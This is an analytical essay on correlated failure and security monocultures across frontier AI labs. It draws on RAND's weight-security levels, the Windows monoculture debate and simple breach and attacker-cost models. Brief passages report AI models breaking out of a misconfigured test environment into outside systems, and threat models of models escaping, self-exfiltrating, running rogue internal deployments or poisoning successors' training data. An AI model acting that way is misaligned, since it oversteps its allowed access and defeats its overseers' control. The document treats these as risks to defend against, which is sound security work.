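# One Security Design or Many: Correlated Failure and Uneven Protection Across AI Labs

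## What AI labs protect and what a shared security design means

Frontier AI labs are the companies and projects that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each has a defensive architecture, which is the combination of hardware, software, procedures and people that protects its models and secrets from attackers. The labs could all adopt one architecture, or each could build its own. A security monoculture exists when many organisations rely on the same defensive design or component and so share its flaws. Diversity means using designs different enough that one flaw does not affect them all. A common design lets labs pool money and scarce experts to build and check it, but it also creates a risk of correlated failure, in which several labs' defences fail together from one shared cause.

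### What a lab defends

An AI lab's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that training takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and engineering, and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of this and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the structure of the network before training), which the weights themselves may reveal. The developer's restrictions and monitoring do not carry over to the copy. However, a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block.

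Unlike model weights, training methods are not protected by their size. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. An important method may fit into a few sentences. It can be found in code, documents and researchers' heads, and can leak in a conversation at a party. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen method helps a thief who has the necessary computing power, data and engineers to build successive generations of better models. One indication of the value of this knowledge is that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms.

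A lab also has to keep its models intact. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its security aims to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of them. An attacker who alters the weights or the training data leaves the lab with a model that looks like its own but behaves differently. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether the outputs it serves come from a particular set of weights. While building the prototype, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault.

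Labs also need containment, which means keeping a model under test from reaching systems outside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three break-ins by Claude models to a misconfigured test environment at a third party.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level to match each class. The table gives one of the many requirements at each level.

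| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources behind one operation | One requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's access | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, even for authorised staff |
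| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Each level includes the requirements of those below it. RAND also requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strong attackers may hold zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them, so any one layer may fail without warning. When a lab layers different defences, an attacker must defeat all of them. Diversity between labs doesn't give this protection, because an attacker who faces five labs with five designs may need to defeat only one.

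Strength in one area of security does not make up for a gap in another. RAND catalogues 38 methods of attack, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and many of them are enough on their own to reach a model's weights. If a lab forgets a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine, an attacker can steal that copy and avoid the lab's stronger defenses.

RAND defined its classes of attacker by people and budgets, which leaves out the labs' own models, a threat that labs now take seriously. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, treats a model in use inside a company as a possible insider threat that might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, lists eight routes by which Anthropic thinks its models could cause catastrophic harm. They include escaping the company's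 systems, running a lasting rogue deployment inside them, and poisoning the training data of later models. Ordinary tools also pose a risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a coding assistant with broad access may give restricted information to staff who aren't cleared to see it.

### Where the labs stand

In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of the nonprofit Palisade Research placed most labs between SL2 and SL3, calling this an informed guess. The speaker had earlier worked on Anthropic's security team. Later estimates are somewhat higher but still rest largely on what the companies disclose.

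Anthropic has disclosed the most. In May 2025 it reported new protections against non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten such controls. It notes that they are not meant to stop states with new chains of zero-days or "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's next report, reports that Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers. The company also expects the task to get harder, partly because its computing now spreads across more providers, some with less mature security than others.

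*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. It notes that a few measures meet a higher level. For example, Anthropic lets only pre-approved software run on staff devices, which is an SL4 requirement. The essay relies on company documents and reported lapses, and cites no audit. One such lapse was the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, when contractors obtained a key to the model, though not its weights.

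An unqualified SL3 rating seems generous for Anthropic, at least. RAND's definition of SL3 covers insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, but Anthropic excludes people who can access the weights from the threats it claims to protect against. By its own description, Anthropic is near SL3 against outside criminals and lower against its own staff. Less is public about OpenAI, and none of these assessments places any lab at SL4.

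RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. By October 2026 Anthropic had built prototypes of isolated environments, mainly to learn how much they would slow its researchers, but had not added equivalent physical security. Its next target is a broad hardening of internal systems in July 2027. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

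### One project, one design or some common parts

People who speak of "shared" security for AI may have quite different arrangements in mind.

One is a single project that holds all frontier capability, as might happen if a government merged the labs. Attackers and defenders would then focus on the same organisation. Labs could not fail together because only one would exist, but that would also leave no other lab to fall back on. The merger would not determine the project's security design, which could still protect the weights with eight different kinds of layers.

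Suppose five labs use the same access system, the same kind of isolated network and the same staff procedures, but each has its own machines, keys and models. An exploit (a working method of using a flaw to break in) that succeeds against the access system at one lab will probably work at the other four with little extra effort. A bribed employee or a carelessly set permission, by contrast, exposes only one lab. The risk of sharing a design therefore depends on how much of the danger comes from the design and how much from the way each lab runs it.

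Labs that build their own security designs can still depend on the same cloud or encryption library. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report, its major commercial models run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own service. Even if the layers of security inside each lab are independent of one another, different labs may use the same layers. RAND distinguishes flaws peculiar to one target from flaws in widely used software. The second kind is harder to find. It is also worth more, because a state can pay once for the discovery and use it in many operations, although each use risks revealing the flaw.

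None of these arrangements follows from a common minimum standard. A standard sets out what a defence must achieve or which measures it must contain, and each lab builds its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares policies that twelve companies wrote separately and finds that protecting model weights is a common element. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry once models can automate AI research, though the company does not commit to meeting it alone. The policy calls for each developer to make a strong argument that its protections suffice, without prescribing a fixed set of controls. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may therefore disagree about what a good argument looks like.

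The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is more specific, with 43 controls built on an existing catalogue from the US standards agency NIST. Two labs could still meet them with different machines and suppliers, but detailed requirements do push labs somewhat towards similar designs. At SL5, RAND would restrict hardware and software to what a lab develops itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. If labs all develop their own, their systems will diverge, but if only one supplier qualifies and every lab turns to it, the result will be an unplanned monoculture.

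### Theft, tampering and outage

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (nobody takes what they should not have), integrity (nobody tampers with it) and availability (the system works when people need it). RAND's levels measure only the confidentiality of model weights, so a lab's SL rating does not directly show how well it resists tampering or keeps its service running. The aims can conflict. At SL5, a lab must put security well ahead of availability, even if that means refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair an urgent fault.

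A thief usually needs to breach only one lab. The Palisade talk gives the F-35 fighter as a precedent. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and Chinese attackers stole much of the design by breaching some of the less secure ones, despite good security at the others. Similarly, nobody can recall stolen weights, and stealing a second, comparable model adds little to the first theft. The same holds for a model that copies itself out. But this reasoning assumes labs of about equal capability. If one lab is far ahead, a thief who wants the best model has to break into that lab, and a weak defence at a trailing competitor matters less.

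Tampering is harder to classify, because the harm depends on how much relies on the altered model. An attacker could do the main damage by planting a hidden trigger in a single model, if thousands of businesses use that model or a lab relies on it to write the code for its successor. People could still use sound models at other labs to check the suspect one. An attacker would have to get into several labs to leave no trustworthy model to check against.

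An outage usually has to hit several labs to cause widespread harm, because when one lab's service stops, many customers can move to another at some cost and inconvenience. To deprive a whole economy of AI, an attacker must stop most of the large providers at once, and the most direct way is to attack a cloud or a piece of software that they all depend on. Customers tied to one supplier are an exception, because they lose their AI service when that supplier alone fails.

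Which risk matters more therefore depends on whether an attacker needs to breach one lab or all of them. If a common design is as strong as the separate ones it replaces, it makes a breach of at least one lab less likely but a breach of all of them together more likely. With separate designs, an attacker who needs every lab has to start over at each, while one who needs only a single lab can look for the weakest.

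## Expert arguments about software monocultures since 2003

Security experts were arguing over whether computers should share a common design or use separate ones long before AI labs had weights to protect. The dispute began with Microsoft Windows, which ran on nearly all personal computers in the early 2000s, and worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Some of the arguments apply to AI labs almost unchanged, but others depend on having millions of similar machines and don't apply to a handful of labs.

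### The case against a Windows monoculture

In September 2003, a trade group that had long warned regulators about Microsoft's dominance published *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). *CyberInsecurity* argued that the dominance of Windows was a danger in itself, whatever Microsoft did to improve it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later revised part of the argument. Dan Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of a security consultancy after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

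The argument starts from how many computers ran the same software. By one market estimate, Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. A flaw in one computer was therefore present in nearly all of them, and what an attacker learned from studying one applied to the rest.

When computers are alike, an attack can cascade, because a worm that takes over one computer uses it to attack others. Nimda and Slammer, two worms of the early 2000s, spread fast because the next computer was usually much like the last. Slammer used a flaw for which a fix had been available for six months, and Nimda could get in through any of five flaws.

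A backup generator is useful because it rarely breaks down at the same time as the main one, but a second computer with the same flaw as the first falls to the same worm, so it cannot stop a cascade of failures. In his 2018 essay *A Rubicon*, Geer went further and argued that extra copies add to the risk when the opponent is intelligent, since each one repeats the weakness.

On this view, using more than one kind of computer limits a cascade, just as planting more than one crop limits a farmer's losses. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications that competitors needed to build compatible products, because different systems are of little use if they can't work together.

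The report separately complains that Microsoft's products were badly made. It estimates that they had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems. This figure was derived from estimates that Microsoft's systems had four to six times as much code, and from an assumption that flaws grow with the square of the amount of code, rather than from a count of flaws. Even if the figure was right, it was a criticism of one product. A common design for AI labs could be smaller and better checked than the separate designs it replaced, in which case the complaint about quality would not apply, though the argument about shared flaws still would.

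### The exception for unique targets

Geer and colleagues thought that only two kinds of attack could threaten a whole society. One was the cascade. The other was an attack on something unique and indispensable, such as an airport's flight control or the computers that handle emergency calls. They did not prescribe diversity for these targets, because a society can identify them and concentrate its defenders around them. They believed that enough trained people could protect such targets, and that advanced countries had largely paid for this protection already. They saw the problem at the edges of the network, where people with no security training owned powerful computers.

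Geer restated the exception later that year in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a published exchange with Dave Aucsmith. The two disagreed about most things, but Aucsmith did not contest this part. Geer's examples of unique targets were the approach radar at Reagan National Airport in Washington, the Fedwire payments system and the GPS satellites. He said they needed layered defences and replication, and that whether they got them depended on how much the authorities would spend.

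Frontier labs are much more like the radar than like home computers, because there are few of them, they are well known, and professionals run their systems. By the 2003 reasoning, a lab first needs a great deal of money and expert attention in one place. That supports, or at least does not weaken, the case for pooling effort on a common design.

However, the exception holds only if the concentrated protection exists. Labs at about SL3 do not have it, since that level is not meant to stop states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. Being identifiable mainly helps the attacker when a target is famous and valuable but has ordinary defences.

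A lab can be both a unique target and a member of a monoculture, because labs build their unique systems out of common parts. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* guesses that a full list of the software researchers use at one frontier lab would be longer than the essay itself. The essay adds that some of the specialised hardware RAND suggests for SL5 did not yet exist.

Nothing replaces the approach radar if it fails, but a lab with close competitors is not quite "unique" in that sense. A thief can choose among labs with similar models, so every one of them needs the protection that Geer reserved for a few irreplaceable systems. In *A Rubicon*, Geer argued that countries should keep the number of such critical points as small as they can, because each needs military-grade defence. Applied to theft, his argument supports having fewer organisations with frontier weights. It is much less useful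 for deciding whether those organisations should share a security design.

### What diversity costs, and how much exists already

Aucsmith's short reply to Geer was mostly about money. Aucsmith argued that organisations standardise on one kind of computer because buying, running and maintaining several kinds costs more, and because their in-house software would have to work on each. Similarly, an airline picks a few types of aircraft and accepts the risk that a design defect will ground one of them, rather than flying as many types as possible.

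The airline comparison is weaker than it looks because attackers search software for flaws, whereas nobody searches an aircraft's design for a defect in order to ground the fleet on a chosen day. But the argument that separate designs take more resources applies strongly to labs, because few people can build defences against states, and five labs with five designs must divide those people five ways. AI may change how much work separate designs take. In his April 2026 essay on "instant software", Schneier counts the variety of AI-written code among the things that help defenders, according to a summary on daily.dev.

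Aucsmith also turned the biological comparison around. Living things vary in their defences but share the same basic chemistry, because evolution found an efficient process and kept it. Computers, on this account, should likewise have standard interfaces and varied defences, such as firewalls and antivirus programs. Geer (2004) used nearly the same example the following year in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, a debate against Microsoft's Scott Charney, observing that the genes all life has in common are also the ones organisms protect most heavily. Both accepted a common core, but Geer added that it has to be the best-defended part. For labs, that would mean sharing a few components, such as the device that holds encryption keys, only after checking them far more thoroughly than the rest.

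In a passage that Geer read out in the debate, the security engineer Marcus Ranum denied that a Windows monoculture existed. He argued that each machine had its own settings, updates, firewall rules and antivirus product, and that the word "monoculture" would apply only if all of these matched. In *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, a message to a mailing list, Ranum (2005) called the concept "ridiculous" and added that the cost of administering systems rises steeply as they become more varied.

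Geer answered that machines form a monoculture once enough of them share a vulnerability, even if they are not identical, and that people may not notice this threshold until they have passed it. The idea of a threshold comes from the study of epidemics, where a disease dies out if enough of the population is immune, even though some individuals could still catch it. *The monoculture debate*, a blog post from the time, quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten, who thought Geer relied too heavily on biology.

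Felten's criticism seems fair of the speech as a whole, but one of Geer's points doesn't depend on biology. Differences in updates protect machines only from known flaws, which some owners have fixed. Shared exposure is therefore widest for flaws that only the attacker knows, and the local differences Ranum lists help least against them. Labs that worry about states have to worry about these flaws, called zero-days, so Geer's argument is the stronger one for those labs.

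### Schneier's change of emphasis

Seven years after the report, Schneier returned to the subject in a printed exchange with Ranum. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still held that a monoculture is dangerous because one attack can affect everyone, but he found three faults in the original analysis.

Schneier first conceded much of Ranum's point. The particularly virulent Storm worm infected between one and ten million of the more than one billion computers it might have infected, or at most about 1%. The rest avoided infection because of antivirus software, network rules or other local differences, and because defenders could issue updates quickly.

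The 2003 report also played down the extra expertise that diversity requires. An organisation running two operating systems needs more expertise than one running a single system, though not twice as much, since some of it overlaps. Schneier judged one system locked down by experts to be far more secure than two set up by less expert staff, and quoted Mark Twain's advice to put all your eggs in one basket and guard the basket.

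The last objection weakens the case for the remedy that Schneier had co-signed. A rule that no system may exceed half the market can leave as few as two systems, which is hardly better than one and far short of the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grew. Worse, a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so a second kind of component gives attackers a second set of flaws to try.

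The first part of that last objection, that two variants are little better than one, applies if a flaw stops half the world's desktop computers. Two variants help more with AI services, because customers can often switch providers. The second part, about the weakest component, assumes a single network in which an intruder can move from one machine to the next. Separate labs do not form such a network, but a thief who would settle for any of their models can still target the least secure lab.

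Reactions to the exchange at the time made a similar distinction. The security research firm Securosis, discussing Ranum's half, noted that attackers now mostly wanted to steal data quietly. It expected software variety to slow them down at each target but not keep them out, because small software makers make the same kinds of programming errors as large ones. A reader replied that variety may even make theft easier, because attackers have more places to look for a flaw, and that the dangers of monoculture would return in a war where the aim was to destroy systems.

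Schneier's later writing leans back towards diversity and slack, mostly in connection with outages. The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* quotes a 2020 piece in which Schneier wanted to put inefficiency back into systems to make them more flexible under stress. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike hit millions of Windows computers, Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, blamed companies for giving up resilience for convenience. This doesn't contradict the 2010 advice, because relying on a single well-guarded system can be a sensible defence against intruders even though it protects poorly against a bad update from the system's own maker.

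### The Air Force workshop

The most useful contribution came from a practical decision. The US Air Force planned to make all new desktop computers run virtually the same versions of an operating system and set of applications, and asked whether this was wise. On 30 October 2007, 18 speakers from universities and industry met to discuss it. Together with Ken Birman, a colleague at Cornell University, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported what they concluded. (This is the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who is not the Schneier of the 2003 report.)

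Birman and Schneider sorted attacks by the source of the flaw they exploit, rather than asking whether a monoculture is safe in general. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a system, technology attacks exploit design or programming errors in the software itself, and trust attacks exploit one machine's misplaced trust in another.

| Class of attack | Who introduces the flaw | With one common design | With many designs |
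|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The administrator or user | Experts can build and lock one careful set-up | Somebody, somewhere, almost certainly makes a mistake |
| Technology | The maker of the software | One exploit works on every machine | One exploit works on some machines only |
| Trust | The architect of the network | Fewer kinds of flaw give a first way in | More kinds of flaw do, and one entry may open the rest |

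The row on trust covers a case in which diversity helps the attacker, even though it limits the spread of a technology attack. The Air Force grouped its machines into enclaves, and computers in the same enclave trusted each other more than they trusted outsiders. An intruder who takes over one machine can use that trust to reach the rest of the enclave. If the machines are all different, the intruder has more flaws to choose from and needs only one to get in.

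Participants advised the Air Force to go ahead with its common desktop. They believed that configuration mistakes were the largest source of vulnerability and the easiest for attackers to exploit, and that a single configuration built by experts would remove many of them. They expected attackers to then switch to technology attacks, against which a monoculture is especially weak. They therefore proposed that the Air Force also have automated diversity ready, in which software randomly changes each copy of a program without changing what the program does.

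This works because many exploits depend on low-level details. An attacker may need to know the exact place in memory where a program keeps its data. If every copy keeps it somewhere different, an exploit written for one copy fails on another, typically within two to four instructions. Administrators still have one system to learn, configure and update, while the attacker faces thousands of slightly different ones. The combination keeps the benefit of a monoculture against configuration attacks and restores some of the benefit of diversity against technology attacks, with little extra work for staff. The participants urged a quick move from Windows XP to Windows Vista because Vista already randomised the operating system's memory this way. The article that followed, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009), called the combination "a very sensible defense".

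Schneider and Birman acknowledged the limits of this randomization. It only makes attacks less likely to succeed, and researchers had already defeated some versions of it. Later experiments measure how well it holds up. It does not cover programs in interpreted languages, including Python, the main language of AI research. When it blocks an attack, the program usually crashes, so an attempted theft becomes an outage, and the crash records may reveal the random arrangement. The Air Force had reason to dislike this tradeoff because its command systems must keep running in combat, but a lab guarding its weights should welcome it, since a crashed server does far less harm than a stolen model.

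Random variation does not remove every drawback of variety either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did Concentration Exacerbate the CrowdStrike Outage?* (2024), which defends concentrated markets, quotes Birman and Schneider's view that diversity, "whether artificial or true", increases the number of distinct attacks that can succeed somewhere. An attacker who needs to compromise only one of thousands of machines can keep guessing at the random arrangement until a guess is right.

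More seriously, the participants had no figures on how common each class of attack was. They thought the National Security Agency probably did, but the workshop was unclassified. Their case for the common desktop rests on a belief about configuration attacks that can be tested against vulnerability records. *Diversity*, a 2007 post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, weighed the same considerations and reached the opposite conclusion. It judged a similar common desktop for the federal government to be easier to maintain but probably more exposed to zero-days. It argued that planning and money can overcome the drawbacks of diversity but not those of a monoculture. The disagreement is largely about which attacks to expect. The workshop's advice suits a defender who fears careless set-up, while one who fears a well-funded attacker exploiting unknown flaws has more reason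 to side with CERIAS.

Experts also disagreed about standards. The workshop report treats any successful standard as a kind of monoculture, because everyone who follows it inherits its mistakes. Geer had rejected this view in 2004, arguing that the danger lies in common code. Geer said a flaw in a network management protocol had become serious because almost everyone used the same program to implement it. Each position is right about a different kind of error. Separate implementations can avoid sharing a programming error, but they can't avoid sharing a bad instruction in the standard. A common security standard for AI labs would therefore leave them with some shared risk even if no two ran the same code.

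### The three classes at AI labs

Labs have already had trouble of each kind. The misconfigured test environment that let Claude models break into outside systems was a configuration failure, though it was exploited by the models under test rather than by an outside attacker. By the workshop's reasoning, a single test set-up built by experts should make such mistakes rarer. The labs had already gone some way towards that. The Next Web's *The AI hacking story was never about the models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all named the same testing company, Irregular, when they disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations. Relying on one specialist helps only if somebody checks the specialist's work, and when that check fails, several labs may be exposed together.

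The clearest case of a technology flaw is a programming error in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use the company's AI chips. According to the Longterm Wiki, the error was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity and affected all the major cloud providers at once. It is not known to have led to a theft of weights, but it was widespread in the way that worried Geer. Careful configuration by a lab does not remove an error in a supplier's code, and switching cloud providers would not have avoided this one.

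The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 resembles a trust attack. On the day the company began the model's limited release, the people involved got in with a contractor's credentials, without having to defeat the company's main defences. Neither a common design nor separate ones deal with this directly. The workshop's remedy was to give each user and machine only the access its task requires, which a lab has to do with either design. Variety among contractors would give attackers more ways in, as variety among machines did in an enclave.

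### From millions of machines to a few chosen labs

The worm was already outdated as a model of the threat when the experts met in 2007. In *A Rubicon*, Geer dates the change to around 2006, when professionals took over from people who broke into computers to show off. Professionals keep their discoveries secret and aim at particular victims. This change weakens several arguments on both sides of the old debate when they are applied to AI labs.

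The local differences that reassured Ranum and Schneier offer no such reassurance against an attacker who has chosen one lab. A worm fails on unusual machines because it runs the same routine everywhere, whereas a team can spend months learning a lab's settings and adapt its exploit to them. Storm missed 99% of its possible victims, but a similar rate would not be reassuring for model weights, because a single theft would be a serious failure even if every other lab kept its weights secure.

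Geer's case for diversity is also weaker when applied to AI labs. In 2004 Geer argued that more varied systems would demand more skill from attackers and so reduce the number of amateurs, who also gave professionals cover. Amateurs are not the main threat to a frontier lab. Diversity may make an operation take more effort for a state agency, but it won't put the work beyond the agency's ability. An intrusion also usually can't spread automatically from one lab to another, as infections did between desktop computers. The intruder must decide to attack the next lab, except where both labs depend on the same supplier or contractor.

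The danger of an exploit that works on every lab using the same component does carry over. In *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, a 2014 Lawfare article, Geer had already moved the concern from Windows to small devices and their chips, which owners seldom watch or update.

Labs that run many copies of one AI agent may also be recreating the large population of identical machines in the original argument. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that one hostile instruction or unfamiliar situation can make every copy of an agent fail in the same way at the same time. Because the copies all confidently reach the same answer, people may take their agreement as confirmation. A lab with its own buildings, networks and security staff would still have this weakness if it used copies of a single model to write and check its code.

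## Mathematical models of breaches and attackers' costs

The Air Force's advisers favoured a common desktop because they believed careless configuration was the main danger, but they had no figures to check this. Nobody has good figures for AI labs either. Simple models can show which figures matter most and how large an error in one would reverse the choice between a common design and separate ones, though they can't supply the figures themselves.

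### The chance of losing one lab and of losing all

Suppose an attacker has a chance p₁ of breaching the first of n labs in a given year, p₂ of breaching the second, and so on. Suppose also that the defences fail independently, so that a breach at one lab makes a breach at another neither more nor less likely. Lab i then gets through the year with probability 1 − pᵢ, and all the labs get through with the product of these probabilities. In every other case the attacker has breached somebody, so

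P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

To breach every lab, the attacker has to beat each defence in turn:

P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each extra lab raises the chance that at least one is breached and lowers the chance that all are. The chance of at least one breach is never lower than the weakest lab's own risk, however secure the others are.

Suppose five hypothetical labs face independent yearly breach risks of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Their chances of avoiding a breach multiply to 0.455, so the chance of at least one breach is 54.5%. The chance that all five are breached in the same year is 0.0015%, or about one year in 67,000. If the labs instead share one design with a yearly risk of 10%, and any failure of that design breaches all five, the chance of at least one breach and the chance of five are both 10%.

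| Labs breached in a year | Five separate designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 90% |
| One | 40.7% | 0 |
| Two | 12.2% | 0 |
| Three | 1.5% | 0 |
| Four | 0.08% | 0 |
| All five | 0.0015% | 10% |

Which design is worse depends on how bad it is to lose all five labs. If the harm of losing some labs but not all is 1, and the harm of losing all five is H, the expected harm is about 0.545 + 0.000015H with separate designs and 0.1H with the shared one. The shared design is therefore worse only if losing all five labs does more than about 5.5 times the harm of losing only some.

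Some security specialists doubt that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, replied that probability is the right way to express uncertainty, and that people had once raised a similar objection to using it for software failures. Their reply holds when nobody knows the attacker's plans. But the formulas above assume that each of the five labs faces a separate danger, while a real attacker may compare them and choose one. If there is only one attempt a year, at the weakest lab, the chance of a breach with separate designs is 30% rather than 54.5%, and the break-even value of H drops to 3.

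### When labs share part of the risk

Real labs would fall somewhere between these extremes. Each would keep its own staff and settings even under a common design, and labs with separate designs would still buy some of the same parts. To allow for this, let c be the yearly chance that an attacker exploits a flaw that every lab shares, and let q be the chance that a particular lab falls for a reason of its own. No lab falls only if the shared flaw causes no breach and every lab also avoids its own trouble, so

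P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

P(all) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

With five labs and c and q both at 5%, the chance of at least one breach is 26.5% and the chance of a breach at all five is about 5%. Each lab's risk is 9.75%. The next table keeps that figure fixed and changes only how much of the risk the labs share.

| Source of each lab's 9.75% risk | At least one breach | All five breached |
|---|---|---|
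| Entirely its own | 40.1% | 0.0009% |
| Half shared, half its own | 26.5% | 5.0% |
| Entirely shared | 9.75% | 9.75% |

The chance of losing every lab is almost exactly c. The chance of five separate accidents in one year adds only 0.00003 of a percentage point, so a shared flaw with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance would be about 3,000 times as likely. Reliability engineers call this kind of split a beta-factor model. They use it because even a small chance of a shared failure can cancel most of the benefit of spare equipment. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a related result for groups of AI agents built on one underlying model. However many agents a group contains, its expected loss in the worst cases stays above a floor set by the shared model. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and have not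 fitted the theory to data.

Suppose the risk from each lab's own weaknesses (q) and the risk from the shared flaw (c) both start at 5%, and the five labs can halve only one of them. Halving q at every lab cuts the chance of at least one breach from 26.5% to 16.3%, while halving c cuts it only to 24.6%. Halving q barely changes the chance of losing all five, while halving c cuts it from 5% to 2.5%. Labs that mainly fear theft should therefore start with their own weaknesses, unless the shared flaw is much cheaper to fix.

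Independent failure is the assumption most likely to be wrong. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), drawing on older probability models, treats independent failure of different programs as possible but probably unlikely, and experiments have tested this assumption. If it does not hold, some of the risk the formula assigns to q belongs in c.

The same multiplication applies within a single lab, where it favours the defender. If four layers each fail 20% of the time and are independent, they all fail together only 0.16% of the time. If all four share a flaw that has a 1% chance of being exploited, that figure rises to nearly 1.2%, about seven times as much. Five labs could share one design made of four different layers and keep most of this benefit.

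Counting the designs in use can overstate diversity. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012), in *Software diversity*, borrowed a measure from ecology that gives more weight to the common types. In one version, the effective number of designs is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. The desktop operating systems of 2011, with market shares of 91%, 6% and 3%, count as 1.2 systems by this formula. If four of five labs relied on the same cloud and the fifth on another, the effective number of clouds would be about 1.5.

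### What an attacker pays

Yearly probabilities leave out the attacker's budget. In a second invented example, working exploits for five labs' separate designs cost 5, 8, 12, 30 and 40 units, and each use of an exploit against a lab costs an additional 1 unit. A shared design, built with pooled money, costs 25 units to break. An attacker who wants to breach a given number of labs, and doesn't care which, buys the cheapest exploits first.

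| Labs the attacker wants | Cost with separate designs | Cost with the shared design |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 26 |
| Two | 15 | 27 |
| Three | 28 | 28 |
| Four | 59 | 29 |
| Five | 100 | 30 |

When labs use separate designs instead of a shared one, an attacker needs more units to breach four or five labs but fewer to breach one or two. An attacker with 20 units can breach two labs with separate designs but can't break the shared design. An attacker with 30 units can breach three labs with separate designs or all five that share one. The two totals are equal at three labs because the three easiest exploits together take 25 units, the same as breaking the shared design. With other values, the totals would cross at a different point.

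If one lab has by far the best model and also the best defences, a common design can make that model easier to steal. In this example, stealing it costs 41 units under separate designs and 26 after the lab adopts the common design, even though the common design protects the average lab better. A common design helps against this thief only if it is at least as hard to break as the leading lab's own, which is a much stricter test than improving on the average lab's defences.

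Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. They found that with enough fronts the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if the defender has an advantage on each, and that defenders sometimes give up without a fight. Society is in a similar position if the theft of any one frontier model is a disaster, except that Clark and Konrad's single defender can divide its effort among the fronts, while competing labs each guard only their own.

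A fixed price of 25 units also doesn't determine how many attackers will try. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared system becomes a more attractive target as more organisations rely on it, if the prize grows with their number and the cost of the attack does not. Suppose each breached lab is worth 10 units to the attacker. With separate designs, the attacker profits from breaching only the two cheapest labs, because the third costs 13 units. With the shared design, the attacker breaches all five, spending 30 units to gain 50. But if a second stolen model adds nothing, the prize is 10 units however many labs are breached. The attacker then breaches the cheapest lab under separate designs, for 6 units, but does not attack the shared design.

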